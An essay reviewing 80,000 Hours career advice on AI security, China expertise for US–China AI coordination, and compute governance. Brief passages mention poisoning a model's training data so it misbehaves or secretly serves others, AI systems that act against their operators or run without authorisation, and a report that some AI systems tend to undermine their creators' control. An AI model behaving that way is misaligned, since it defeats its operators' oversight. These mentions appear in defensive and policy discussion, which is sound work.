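The 2026 review covers a narrower subject but includes more kinds of work. 80,000 Hours now argues that most of the worst outcomes from AI would begin with a security failure. An attacker could steal a model or tamper with it, for instance by slipping corrupted examples into its training data so that it misbehaves in certain situations or secretly serves someone else's interests. The review also recommends work on containing AI systems that act against their operators.

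Another new branch is the verification of agreements about AI. Zabel and Muehlhauser raised a version of this in 2019 as a possible research topic, suggesting that cryptography might let an AI project prove to others how it was using its computing power. 80,000 Hours has since made verification one of the main reasons to enter the field. Its recommendation now depends less on preventing theft, but demand for verification depends on whether governments want agreements to verify.

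80,000 Hours warns that many of the employers are small and have few experienced security staff, so a newcomer may get little supervision. It also says that AI changes so quickly that the work can soon be out of date, and that some of what people build may never get much use.

Abbey Chaver, who works at Coefficient Giving, went further and tried to identify the security problems that most lack people. The result, *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, has five entries:

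- protecting model weights and algorithms from theft and tampering
- controlling who can use a model's dangerous abilities
- verifying how others use computing power
- using the work of AI systems safely when nobody can be sure of trusting them
- preventing, detecting and responding to AI systems that run without authorisation

Chaver estimated that about 120 people had contributed significantly to these problems. The list leaves out the security of power grids and other critical infrastructure, tests of how well AI systems can hack, and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Those areas also matter but already attract more money and people. Chaver described the investigation as relatively shallow, so the list is best read as an informed starting point.

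Specialists could influence AI companies in three steps. Researchers at a policy institute define a problem and propose a solution, engineers turn it into something usable, and companies adopt it because they want it or because a standard or law requires it. RAND's work on model weights is already partway through this process, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all refer to it in their safety policies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, publicly promoted the idea of checking where AI chips are located. The idea later appeared in a US government plan, and Nvidia then developed it as a feature. A few researchers can evidently influence large companies, although the *Financial Times* report suggests that adopting RAND's scale is easier than reaching its higher security levels.

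Chaver found the engineering stage weakest. Often nobody outside the AI companies is turning the institutes' proposals into working technology. A specialist who can do this may add more than another person writing proposals, as long as the companies can use the result.

### Schneier's doubt that AI and biology are special

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Bruce Schneier on how insecure electronic voting could break the United States*, the cryptographer and widely read security writer Bruce Schneier called computer security a great way to improve the world, because everything that depends on computers needs it. But he was "less worried" about advanced AI and biological catastrophe. He thought that the security risks of future AI already existed in simpler systems, and that solutions to today's problems would carry over. He advised people to join an organisation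 they believed in and do work that excited them, without trying to find the best possible option.

His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, replied that the stakes would still rise as AI systems took on more tasks. Schneier accepted that a difference in degree can eventually become a difference in kind, and agreed that finding an important organisation and protecting it from a hostile government would do good. The remaining disagreement was mostly about timing, and on that point events have supported Zabel and Muehlhauser. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of the cybersecurity risks, after the model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

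Schneier's claim that solutions carry over is better supported. 80,000 Hours says that AI security still resembles conventional security work, with similar methods and some familiar problems. That weakens the case for training a separate group of specialists from scratch.

Schneier also objected that secrecy about dangerous ideas protects nobody, because ideas are easy to come by but hard to put into practice. Someone in another laboratory will have the same idea within weeks, he argued, and in the meantime secrecy keeps defenders from thinking about it. This is a good argument against hiding the general observation that some defence is weak. It works less well for a harmful genetic sequence, which Bloomfield gave as an example of information worth protecting, because the sequence supplies part of what is needed to put the idea into practice.

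### Won't companies pay for this anyway?

A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model already has a commercial reason to protect it from theft. If that reason is enough for the company to hire a good security team, an applicant who cares about catastrophic risks may be easy to replace.

Ladish replied that commercial motives might be enough to get companies to SL3, and a few of them to SL4, but no further. A company considers its own losses from a theft but has less reason to count the harm to everyone else. Suppose a theft would cost the company $1 billion and the rest of the world $20 billion. A measure that costs $50 million and lowers the chance of theft by two percentage points saves the company an expected $20 million, so it isn't worth buying. For the world as a whole, including the company, the same measure saves an expected $420 million. Competition further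 weakens the incentive, because a company that spends a third of its budget on security will fall behind rivals that don't.

A reader of Bloomfield's review asked whether an organisation could hire ordinary professionals and explain its particular concerns to them. Bloomfield answered with two examples. In the first, contractors for a company with altruistic aims wrote security rules that warned staff against losing the company a sale, although the company wanted better security for other reasons. In the second, a security chief at a large technology company was asked about the damage that leaked AI could do, and recommended that AI companies buy insurance, which would cover only their own losses.

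The reader found this helpful but drew a different conclusion from it. If ordinary professionals mainly need guidance, a small consultancy could provide it, and relatively few people would have to train. Two anecdotes aren't enough to settle this, and Bloomfield agreed that contractors can handle well-defined technical tasks.

A motivated specialist adds most on work that the company's own interests give it too little reason to do, such as defending against states or developing technology that nobody yet wants to buy. But a security engineer can't make a company spend a third of its budget on security. Only its leaders or the law can do that, which is why Ladish thought the government would have to step in. His argument supports training some people to advise governments on security, as well as training engineers.

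### Better protection for whom?

Security protects a company's lead as well as its secrets. Chaver acknowledges that better security may concentrate power or provoke a pre-emptive strike by a rival that cannot steal a powerful system or build one in time. Spying can also slow a race, because a government that learns its rival is further from a breakthrough than it feared has less reason to hurry.

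Bloomfield considered security a fairly safe choice in this respect, because attacks often hurt people outside the company and preventing them usually makes the world safer, even if the company does little good. This argument is convincing for customers' personal data but less so for model weights, since someone who thinks a company is behaving recklessly has little reason to help it stay ahead.

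The best reply is that a company with a secure lead can use it to be careful. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a rival can steal the finished model, the leader can't count on having that time. But Anthropic's delay also supports the objection. The company is waiting partly for its security to improve, so specialists who improve it faster may lead the company to train a more powerful model sooner.

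Government help raises the same problem on a larger scale. A few sites are easier to guard than many, so pursuing SL5 favours concentrating AI development. Ladish favoured a partnership between government and companies, but he worried about any government having exclusive control over such a powerful technology and wanted ways to hold that government to account. Specialists therefore need to judge the employer as well as the job, though these concerns don't make security work a bad choice in general.

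### Can anyone keep out a determined state?

In Wiblin and Harris' interview, Schneier said that attack is easier than defence and that the US National Security Agency could get into almost any computer it wanted. He still thought defence was useful, because even a powerful government has a limited budget and priorities, and an organisation can make itself so expensive to attack that the government turns to other targets. He gave the example of Google, which had been penetrated by both Chinese and American agencies and had since strengthened its defences so much that it considered itself safe from most states.

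Making theft a little more expensive helps a human rights group more than it helps a leading AI company. The group may be a few hundred places down a government's list of targets, but the company is probably near the top, so the government may try to steal from it anyway.

Ladish was more optimistic about the technology than about the companies. He called the protection of weights one of the most tractable problems in AI safety, because it needs a great deal of money, skill and time but no new fundamental science. There is a detailed plan for SL5, but nobody has yet shown that it works. To show that, a company would have to build an SL5 system and capable attackers would have to try to break into it and fail.

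A state that failed to steal a model's weights might still learn enough about how it was made to train a similar one, if it had the chips. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied RAND's approach to the techniques that make AI systems better. They found 44 methods of attack and proposed a separate five-level security scale. A spy can pick up some of these techniques from a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the two highest levels, a company might have to work in isolated buildings, vet its staff intensively and restrict remote work, travel and communication. Many researchers would dislike these conditions, and some could leave for a competitor with looser rules.

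Partial protection still helps because each higher level keeps out more attackers. How much it helps depends on what those attackers could get without stealing anything.

### What are stolen weights worth?

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

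These figures seriously weaken the 2019 argument. On these estimates, stealing a model that is already on sale gains the thief three to seven months, because anyone who wants a powerful model without a company's safeguards can wait that long and download something similar. Schneier expected something like this in 2019, when he said that AI secrets wouldn't last long and that security would come from moving fast.

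But the gap is measured from models that are already public, and a thief could take an unreleased one. Anthropic released a public version of Mythos eight weeks after announcing that it would hold the model back. A thief who copied Mythos at the time of the announcement would have gained those eight weeks in addition to the gap.

A lasting intrusion would help an attacker much more than a single theft. RAND notes that most intrusions by the most advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. An intruder who stays inside a company could copy each new model as soon as it is finished, and so would never fall behind. A gain of a few months may also matter a great deal if AI is advancing quickly. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay, and by that standard a gain of three months is substantial too.

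The gap may also be small partly because of copying. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Distillation needs no access to the weights, so guarding them doesn't prevent it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that if companies stop distillation by other means, open-weight models could fall further behind and stolen weights would become more valuable. The commenter thought this strengthened the case for protecting weights.

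Tampering is a separate danger that open-weight models do little to reduce. An attacker who secretly changes a model that armies or power companies rely on could do great harm even if a similar model is free to download.

The case for preventing theft is therefore strong for unreleased models and weak for models already on sale. It also depends on the thief. Criminal gangs, which SL3 is meant to keep out, can usually wait for the next open-weight model. A state that wants every new model before its release has far more to gain from theft, and keeping such a state out would require SL4 or SL5, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reached.

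## China expertise: understanding and coordination between rival powers

Better security can keep China from obtaining American models, but it doesn't affect the models that Chinese companies train themselves. How carefully those companies and their government proceed with AI is a separate problem, and it is the main reason 80,000 Hours now gives for becoming an expert on China.

### Three jobs under one name

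"China expertise" covers three kinds of work. Some specialists explain China to Western organisations, such as a charity deciding whether to fund a laboratory in Beijing. Others try to build cooperation between China and its rivals by organising talks between scientists or drafting rules that both sides might accept. A third group helps one side compete, perhaps by estimating how many advanced chips the other has.

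All of this work needs the same language and many of the same contacts, and one job can involve more than one kind, but the aims can conflict. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials recommended talks on AI safety partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese scientist who joined such talks to discuss shared dangers might be less open after reading that.

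The 2018 guide by Benjamin Todd and Brian Tse was mostly about explaining China. They wanted people who could inform the effective altruism community and connect it with Chinese experts. They had little interest in national competition. In the guide, 80,000 Hours still describes foreign policy as "often focused on national interest", whereas the attitude it wants is to help all people equally.

The 2022 AI review put cooperation first, but it also recommended jobs as China analysts at American and British think tanks, where the work can easily become competitive. 80,000 Hours warns that national security think tanks may be pressured to serve policymakers' desire for a strategic advantage.

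| Kind of work | Typical task | Place in the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining China | Advising a Western funder or AI company on Chinese institutions | Main aim in 2018 |
| Building cooperation | Running unofficial talks or joint safety research | Main aim since 2022 |
| Serving national competition | Assessing a rival's strengths for a government | Never an aim, but think-tank jobs may involve it |

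### The case in 2018

Todd and Tse began by explaining why China matters. In 2017 the Chinese government had announced that it wanted a $150 billion AI industry by 2030. China was also a nuclear power, North Korea's largest trading partner, the largest emitter of carbon dioxide and home to almost a fifth of the people at risk from a pandemic. They ranked it third in the development of transformative AI, after the United States and Britain, and put Britain ahead only because DeepMind was based in London. If anything, they were too cautious, since a Chinese company now makes the best open-weight model.

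They then argued that the West understood China poorly. In 2013, about 198,000 students at American colleges took French and only 61,000 took Chinese, fewer than took Japanese. Todd had studied history at school for 13 years without a module on China. Effective altruism organisations struggled to find anyone who knew both the movement and China, or who had contacts among the relevant Chinese experts.

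The language figures are weaker evidence than they look. Todd and Tse thought India needed fewer specialists because so many Indians speak English and can already fill the gap in knowledge. The same is true of China to a lesser extent, since students there have to learn English and many read it well, even if they speak it less confidently. A Chinese scientist who becomes interested in catastrophic risks may be useful to a Western organisation much sooner than a Western graduate who starts learning Mandarin. The guide invited people from both backgrounds, though it preferred Chinese citizens who were already heavily involved in effective altruism in the West.

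The guide recommended that Western readers spend at least a year in China. Chinese takes English speakers about four times as long to learn as most European languages. Todd and Tse thought 6 to 18 months of full-time study could be enough for conversation, but formal written Chinese took at least several years. Anyone unsure about the path could first try studying in China for a month.

The guide's ideal reader was better at the humanities than at mathematics, and the later advice suits that reader less well. Many of the jobs in the current AI review are in technical safety research. Even for governance research at Chinese institutes, 80,000 Hours says employers typically prefer a first degree in computer science, AI or electronic engineering to one in the humanities. A historian with good Mandarin still has options in translation, dialogue and Western think tanks.

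### Why the guide ruled out mass outreach

People who heard about effective altruism in China often assumed the aim was to win converts there. Todd and Tse rejected this, and 80,000 Hours still calls a broad movement in China "likely unhelpful".

One reason was the charity's own experience. In its early days it had promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate, and years later many people still thought this was its main message, because first impressions last and old articles stay online. A mistake in China could do more harm, because the government is wary of outside groups that try to bring about change from below. If it blacklisted an organisation, the damage would be almost impossible to reverse.

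The early translations also went badly. The first Chinese name for effective altruism used a word for altruism that implied great self-sacrifice, and the whole phrase sounded foreign and a little like a political ideology. One possible translation of "existential risk" was very close to the title of a computer game. The existing English materials often urged readers to give to charities in Africa, although international giving is much rarer in China and foreign nonprofits are not allowed to raise funds there. Todd and Tse suggested that a Chinese text might do better to quote the philosopher Mozi, who wrote about universal concern around 400 BCE, than the Australian philosopher Peter Singer.

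They chose instead to build a few strong relationships with Chinese experts. The decision looks sound, partly because the translation problems showed how little the movement knew about its audience. Chinese scientists and officials have since paid much more attention to AI safety without any mass campaign by effective altruists. But a handful of contacts may give a one-sided picture of such a large country, and outsiders with few other sources would find that hard to notice.

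### A race in which both sides lose

The 2022 review gave a more specific argument for cooperation. Reducing the risk of a global AI disaster is a public good because everyone benefits, including those who did nothing to help. A country that slows its AI industry for safety bears the whole loss but receives only part of the benefit, so it will tend to do too little. If it also hopes to gain from being first, it has another reason to skimp on safety.

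In an invented example, two countries, A and B, split AI benefits worth 10 units, and each can be careful or rush. At equal speed each gets 5, but if only one rushes, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each country that rushes also makes a disaster more likely, which lowers the expected benefit to each country by 2.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
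| **A rushes** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Country A is better off by 1 if it rushes, whatever country B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore rush and end up with 1 each, when they could have had 5. This happens because a country that rushes gains 3 and loses 2, and it ignores the other country's loss of 2.

Promises alone don't change these numbers, but a shared view of the danger or the ability to check on each other could. If both governments believed that rushing would make each country lose 4 instead of 2, being careful would be the better choice for each regardless of what the other did, and they would need no treaty. If each country could quickly see the other rushing and would respond in kind, a country that rushed would soon get 1, not 6, and would do better to stay at 5. China specialists could help with both by carrying evidence about risks between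 the two scientific communities and working out what kinds of inspection each government would tolerate.

The example is simplified. 80,000 Hours points out that companies may not care much about being first, since a latecomer can learn from the leader's research. Drug companies also gain from being first, but regulation, legal liability and the market often stop them from neglecting safety. Those protections are weaker between two rival powers, which share no regulator or court. The example also treats each country as a single actor, but American companies are racing each other too, so an agreement with China would help only if the US government could make them comply.

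80,000 Hours thinks that cooperation will take deliberate effort. It cites power transition theory, which holds that conflict becomes more likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with a dominant country, but notes that scholars dispute the theory and how well it fits the United States and China. The two governments also disagree about legitimate uses of technology. 80,000 Hours offers the protection of the ozone layer as a precedent for success. That case is encouraging, but it was easier because countries had to replace certain chemicals rather than give up a possible military advantage.

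### Chinese interest in AI safety

Cooperation also requires people in China who want it. The older text of the review relied on an early 2020 survey of 49 Chinese AI researchers. According to 80,000 Hours, 71% of them thought the general level of concern about AI safety in China was moderate, 6% thought it was significant, and 96% saw a need for international conventions and safeguards. This evidence is weak because the sample was small and, on the question about concern, the researchers had to guess what other people thought.

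China's first comprehensive rules for generative AI took effect in 2023 and require companies to carry out security assessments. In 2025 the country's *AI governance framework 2.0* listed loss of human control and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as serious threats. Leading Chinese scientists agreed at a dialogue in Shanghai that year that some AI systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Peking University now publish safety research on advanced systems.

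Governments can issue statements more easily than they can exercise restraint, and the wording can mislead foreign readers. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an *anquan* assessment may cover politically sensitive content as well as dangerous capabilities. According to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), the American side in recent talks has concentrated on cyber weaknesses and loss of control, and the Chinese side on regime stability and self-reliance in hardware. Specialists are useful for tasks such as working out which concern lies behind a Chinese document.

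Each side can also think the other is the careless one. After the first official talks on AI in 2024, Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that some Chinese experts thought China had already overtaken the United States in regulating AI. Chinese companies had long faced requirements on watermarking, training data and safety evaluation, while the United States relied on voluntary commitments. Chinese officials and companies therefore had little confidence that Washington would or could regulate its industry.

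Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI in the newsletter ChinAI, has observed that news of Chinese developments seldom appears in English, although Western developments are quickly covered in Chinese. Concordia AI, which Tse later founded in Beijing, tries to narrow this gap. Its newsletter aisafetychina summarised how Chinese experts reacted to the new official dialogue in 2026. One expert, from Tsinghua University, thought a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and proposed narrower projects, such as exchanges on how to test AI systems, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. She also warned that one country might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack by the other.

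AI can now translate Chinese texts cheaply, so specialists who only translate are less valuable. Someone still has to judge which of thousands of documents reflect government policy and which are one professor's opinion.

### Four conditions for making a difference

80,000 Hours is unusually frank about the odds. In the current review, as in the older one, 80,000 Hours lists four conditions for having an outsized impact:

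- The specialist is in a position to influence key decisions at the time when people are making them.
- The specialist has the judgement and knowledge to influence them for the better.
- Advanced AI really does have the potential for great harm or great benefit.
- The problem of coordination is solvable, but would not solve itself.

It considers it somewhat unlikely that all four will hold and concludes that the median person on this path will have little impact. It still recommends the path because success could matter enormously and the fallback options are good.

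The arithmetic supports the pessimism about the median. If each condition had an even chance and they were independent, all four would hold about 6% of the time. At 80% each, the figure would still be only 41%. With a 6% chance, success would have to be worth at least 16 times as much as a safe alternative career to justify the gamble, ignoring the value of the fallback. But the conditions aren't fully independent. Someone with good judgement is more likely to reach an influential position, so the combined chance is somewhat higher than these figures.

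Events since 2022 have made AI's potential for great harm or benefit much harder to doubt, now that leading AI companies hold back models over safety concerns. The timing condition has become harder to meet, because the two governments are already negotiating and a student who begins Mandarin today may miss the decisions that matter most. Solvability is the most uncertain of the four conditions, and the best evidence on it is what dialogue has achieved so far.

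The fallback of using China expertise in a job with a Western employer also deserves some doubt. 80,000 Hours is right that these employers increasingly want people who understand China, but many of them want that knowledge to compete with China. Someone who trained to build cooperation and ended up in such a job could have a good career and still make the AI race slightly worse.

### What unofficial talks have achieved

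Much of the work of building cooperation takes place in track-two dialogues, unofficial talks between experts from different countries. "Track 1.5" talks also include government officials. Unofficial diplomacy with China has a long history. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which now runs several such dialogues, co-hosted a visit to the United States by Chinese table-tennis players in 1972.

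People talk more freely when they don't represent a government and don't have to agree on a public statement. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, told NPR that several dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 had been very substantive. She heard both sides express a sense of shared vulnerability. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, noticed that Chinese participants now considered AI too important not to discuss, even though they felt behind.

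Whether this changes policy is harder to establish. The clearest case involves direct talks between the two countries' militaries, which China cut off after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the US National Security Council, told NPR that her side had floated ideas about the level and topics of renewed contact in track-two talks, then taken them back into official channels to negotiate. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts in 2023.

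In 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan believes that only years of quiet track-two dialogue made this possible. Participants in another long-running dialogue made a more modest claim in an account that Brookings, a US think tank, published before the first official talks on AI. They wrote that they had worked discreetly, partly to help the two governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. Biden and Xi endorsed official talks in November 2023. These took place in Geneva in May 2024, and an unofficial group met in Thailand at about the same time, as DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes.

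These accounts come from people who took part and have a motive to think their time was well spent. Beran is about to become president of the National Committee, but her account is still the most convincing because she received the ideas as an official and can say what happened to them. The nuclear agreement is weaker evidence. Neither government is likely to have wanted a machine to launch its missiles, so they might have reached it anyway, perhaps a little later.

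Other observers see less effect on policy. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes the two countries as further apart on AI governance than at any time in the past decade, and joint research as continuing but having a limited effect on policy. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the US government told agencies to promote American AI abroad and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Scott Kennedy, who runs unofficial talks on economics at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told NPR that such talks can gain time and lay groundwork, but need government support and won't solve the biggest problems on their own.

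The choice of participants may also limit what track-two talks on AI achieve. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, found that most people in recent talks were foreign-policy or military professionals, with few technical experts or industry representatives. Diplomats can agree that testing is important, but judging whether a particular test would work takes technical knowledge. This gap is a reason to want specialists who know both AI and China, and to doubt that another generalist with good Mandarin would add much.

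### The official talks of 2026

The governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, two years after Geneva. Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, before Xi's visit to Washington, that they had signed nothing by September. Experts who spoke to NPR that month thought a breakthrough was unlikely.

At the September summit, China and the United States agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to hold the next exchange in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces the official Chinese list of the summit's results, in which AI is the seventh item.

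*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced the same result as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use this term, President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese list, at least in English, calls it the "AI Dialogue". This difference is harmless in a title, but similar differences over the meaning of "incident" or "control" could matter in an emergency. Berkowitz also noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report.

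In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump, however, had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, which is the reasoning of a player in the payoff table who expects to gain by rushing.

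Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The tone was warm, but they left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent announced the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He spoke of human involvement in "any" military decision, but ruled out autonomous AI only for "major" military actions (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This leaves a large gap, because a drone that chooses its own target in a small skirmish might break the first rule but not the second. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

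So far the talks have not restricted either country's AI companies. An incident channel does not change the reward for rushing in the payoff table, but it could prevent the kind of accident the Tsinghua expert feared, in which one side mistakes a malfunction for an attack. Exchanging test methods could do more over time if it helped the two governments reach the same understanding of the danger.

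The talks have also created work that suits specialists. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argued in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need to talk regularly before an emergency. Somebody has to define what counts as an incident, agree on terms and know whom to call. Knowing whom to call is hard because neither government has a settled system for managing advanced AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes agencies in both countries with overlapping and partial responsibilities. Unofficial contacts can also help. Officials, think tanks and other experts held the third of their roughly annual meetings in Beijing in August 2026, with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

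80,000 Hours says it has not investigated China-focused jobs in the US government or any other government, even though the negotiators are government officials. These jobs may also be among the hardest for a China specialist to get.

### Who can do the work

The obstacles depend on the job and on the applicant's nationality. 80,000 Hours describes roughly the following pattern:

| Job | What helps | What may get in the way |
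|---|---|---|
| Safety research at a Chinese company or university | Strong Chinese and a good publication record | US trade restrictions on some employers |
| Governance research at a Chinese institute | Chinese citizenship and a degree from a top Chinese university | Close ties between the institutes and the state |
| US government job with a security clearance | US citizenship | Time in China or close contact with Chinese nationals |
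| China analyst at a Western think tank | Mandarin and a background in international relations or security | Chinese sanctions, and clearance rules for a few jobs |
| Dialogue and translation | Two languages and good contacts | Few full-time jobs |

The older review sorted its recommendations by citizenship and placed most jobs in China under those best suited to people of Chinese nationality or heritage. In its current review, 80,000 Hours says that there are few hard requirements outside jobs that need a clearance, and that mixed nationalities are often an advantage in work on cooperation. In October 2025, China introduced the K visa, which makes it easier for foreign scientists and engineers to work there. Language and culture remain serious barriers, and foreigners are unlikely in practice to get jobs that involve Chinese state secrets.

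The best way to learn about China is to live there, but doing so may rule a person out of the Western government jobs where the knowledge would be most useful. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, has suggested that a long stay or close, continuing contact with Chinese nationals could make a US security clearance harder to get. 80,000 Hours has heard that even a visit might exclude someone from some Western government jobs.

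The evidence is mixed, however. The Boren Awards, a US programme that pays for future federal employees to study abroad, list China among their preferred countries. Matthew Pottinger worked as a journalist in Beijing from 1998 to 2005 and later became US Deputy National Security Adviser. The reason for the stay seems to matter, and reporting for a foreign newspaper probably causes fewer problems than working for an institution linked to the Chinese government. Pottinger also lived in China when US–China relations were better, so his career is a poor guide for someone who moves there now.

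A job at a Chinese AI company is riskier in this respect. Z.ai, Huawei and SenseTime are all under US trade restrictions, as is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the most active Chinese organisations in international work on AI safety. Working at any of them could make it harder to get a US clearance or to join sensitive projects with American partners. The people best placed to promote cooperation from inside these organisations may therefore be unable to work on it from the American side.

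Chinese nationals face obstacles both in the West and at home. American authorities have increased their scrutiny of Chinese researchers, and the law firm Nixon Peabody noticed a sharp rise in investigations of people with ties to China in early 2025. Since 2020, Britain has vetted students from China and some other countries who want to do postgraduate work in AI. In China, studying abroad for more than six months may disqualify people from certain public jobs, including some in the police. A Chinese student who spends two years studying AI safety at a Western university may therefore lose some career options at home without gaining secure ones abroad.

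Think tanks are open to more people, but political disputes can still disrupt their work. In March 2021, in response to Western sanctions on its officials, China sanctioned several European and British scholars and institutions, including the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on the country. Such sanctions bar people from travelling to China or doing business there, which is a serious handicap for China specialists.

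These restrictions weaken the case for the path in general, but strengthen it for the few people who can get past them. A US citizen who already speaks Mandarin, has spent little time in China and wants to work on AI policy is very hard to replace. A reader without those advantages should probably choose a target employer before deciding whether to move to China. 80,000 Hours advises asking people inside the organisation how they would view the move.

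### How a specialist could do harm

A safety researcher at a Chinese AI company might persuade it to test its models better, but might also speed up the AI race by making its products more reliable and easier to sell. 80,000 Hours says the job can be worthwhile if the company's leaders already care about the risks, because an employee will find it hard to change attitudes from within. Most large Chinese AI companies have done some safety-related work, but often this is little more than testing how well their models resist deliberate attempts to confuse them. Governance jobs carry the same danger, since some look good from outside but mainly help the company succeed.

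The objection applies to American companies too, and 80,000 Hours refers readers to its general guide on working for leading AI developers. But outsiders can find out less about Chinese companies, and a foreigner considering a job at one may know little about its leaders' real views. 80,000 Hours recommends talking to people who work there before accepting an offer.

Acting alone is another danger. If ten people each consider approaching a Chinese ministry with the same proposal, which would backfire, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will go ahead. The mistake can then damage everyone else's relationships. 80,000 Hours therefore tells readers to consult others and to avoid acting unilaterally even when they feel sure they are right. A field that waits for agreement may miss a good opportunity, but that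 seems the better mistake to make in a country where one blacklisting could end an organisation's work.

Talks carry risks even when everyone agrees to them. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that participants might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or unintentionally reveal what their own side's systems can do. The narrow topics the Tsinghua expert favoured are safer, though not all equally so. Two groups can compare definitions of an AI incident without revealing much, but comparing tests for biological weapons knowledge is riskier because a detailed test shows what an attacker would need to know.

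Helping two governments reach a compromise can also have results the specialist did not want. Because AI has many uses, an agreement that reduces the risk of an accident might also make it easier for a government to use the technology against its own citizens. For such cases, 80,000 Hours advises specialists only to weigh the likely benefits and harms and to ask whether the same thing would happen without them.

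Analysts who serve one government can do harm less visibly, by exaggerating Chinese progress to Washington or American hostility to Beijing and so giving that government a reason to hurry. 80,000 Hours advises people whose colleagues have little sympathy for the other country to make a conscious effort to keep understanding its perspective. That is harder for someone whose promotion depends on those colleagues, and few employers on either side will reward it.

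## AI hardware: computing power as a means of influence

The United States and China could rely on each other's promises to develop AI carefully only if each could check that the other was keeping them. Most of what goes into an AI model is hard to check, because code and data fit on a disk. But the chips that train the largest models fill buildings the size of several football fields and use as much electricity as a town, so an outsider can find them. A government can also sometimes stop a rival from buying them. This makes chips a promising target for regulation. Helping to design that regulation is one of the jobs 80,000 Hours now recommends to hardware experts.

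### From a hunch to a research field

The case 80,000 Hours made for hardware careers in 2020 was little more than a commonsense argument that people who understand chips will find some way to help. For example, it said specialists could forecast AI progress, advise governments on making and trading chips, help AI projects prove how much computing power they were using, or help safety-minded AI companies meet their hardware needs.

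Erich Grunewald's 2023 review added a theory of why chips matter for policy. AI progress depends mainly on compute, data and ideas, and models have improved predictably as developers used more compute and data. Ordinary processors can't replace AI chips, which are tens or even thousands of times faster at the calculations involved. Training on older AI chips can cost at least ten times as much as training on recent ones. The supply of recent AI chips therefore limits who can train a leading model. 80,000 Hours thought compute would very likely remain vital until at least 2028.

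Grunewald's list of useful work now includes tasks such as designing ways to monitor large training runs and prototyping security features for chips. It no longer includes meeting AI companies' hardware needs, which might only have sped up the race.

### Why chips are easier to control than data or ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) is the fullest statement of the theory. Its 19 authors come from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. The paper describes four properties that make compute a good target for regulation.

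Large amounts of compute are easy to detect. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and in 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres with a capacity above 100 megawatts. Satellite images show most such buildings but not what the computers inside are doing, and an owner could hide a data centre underground.

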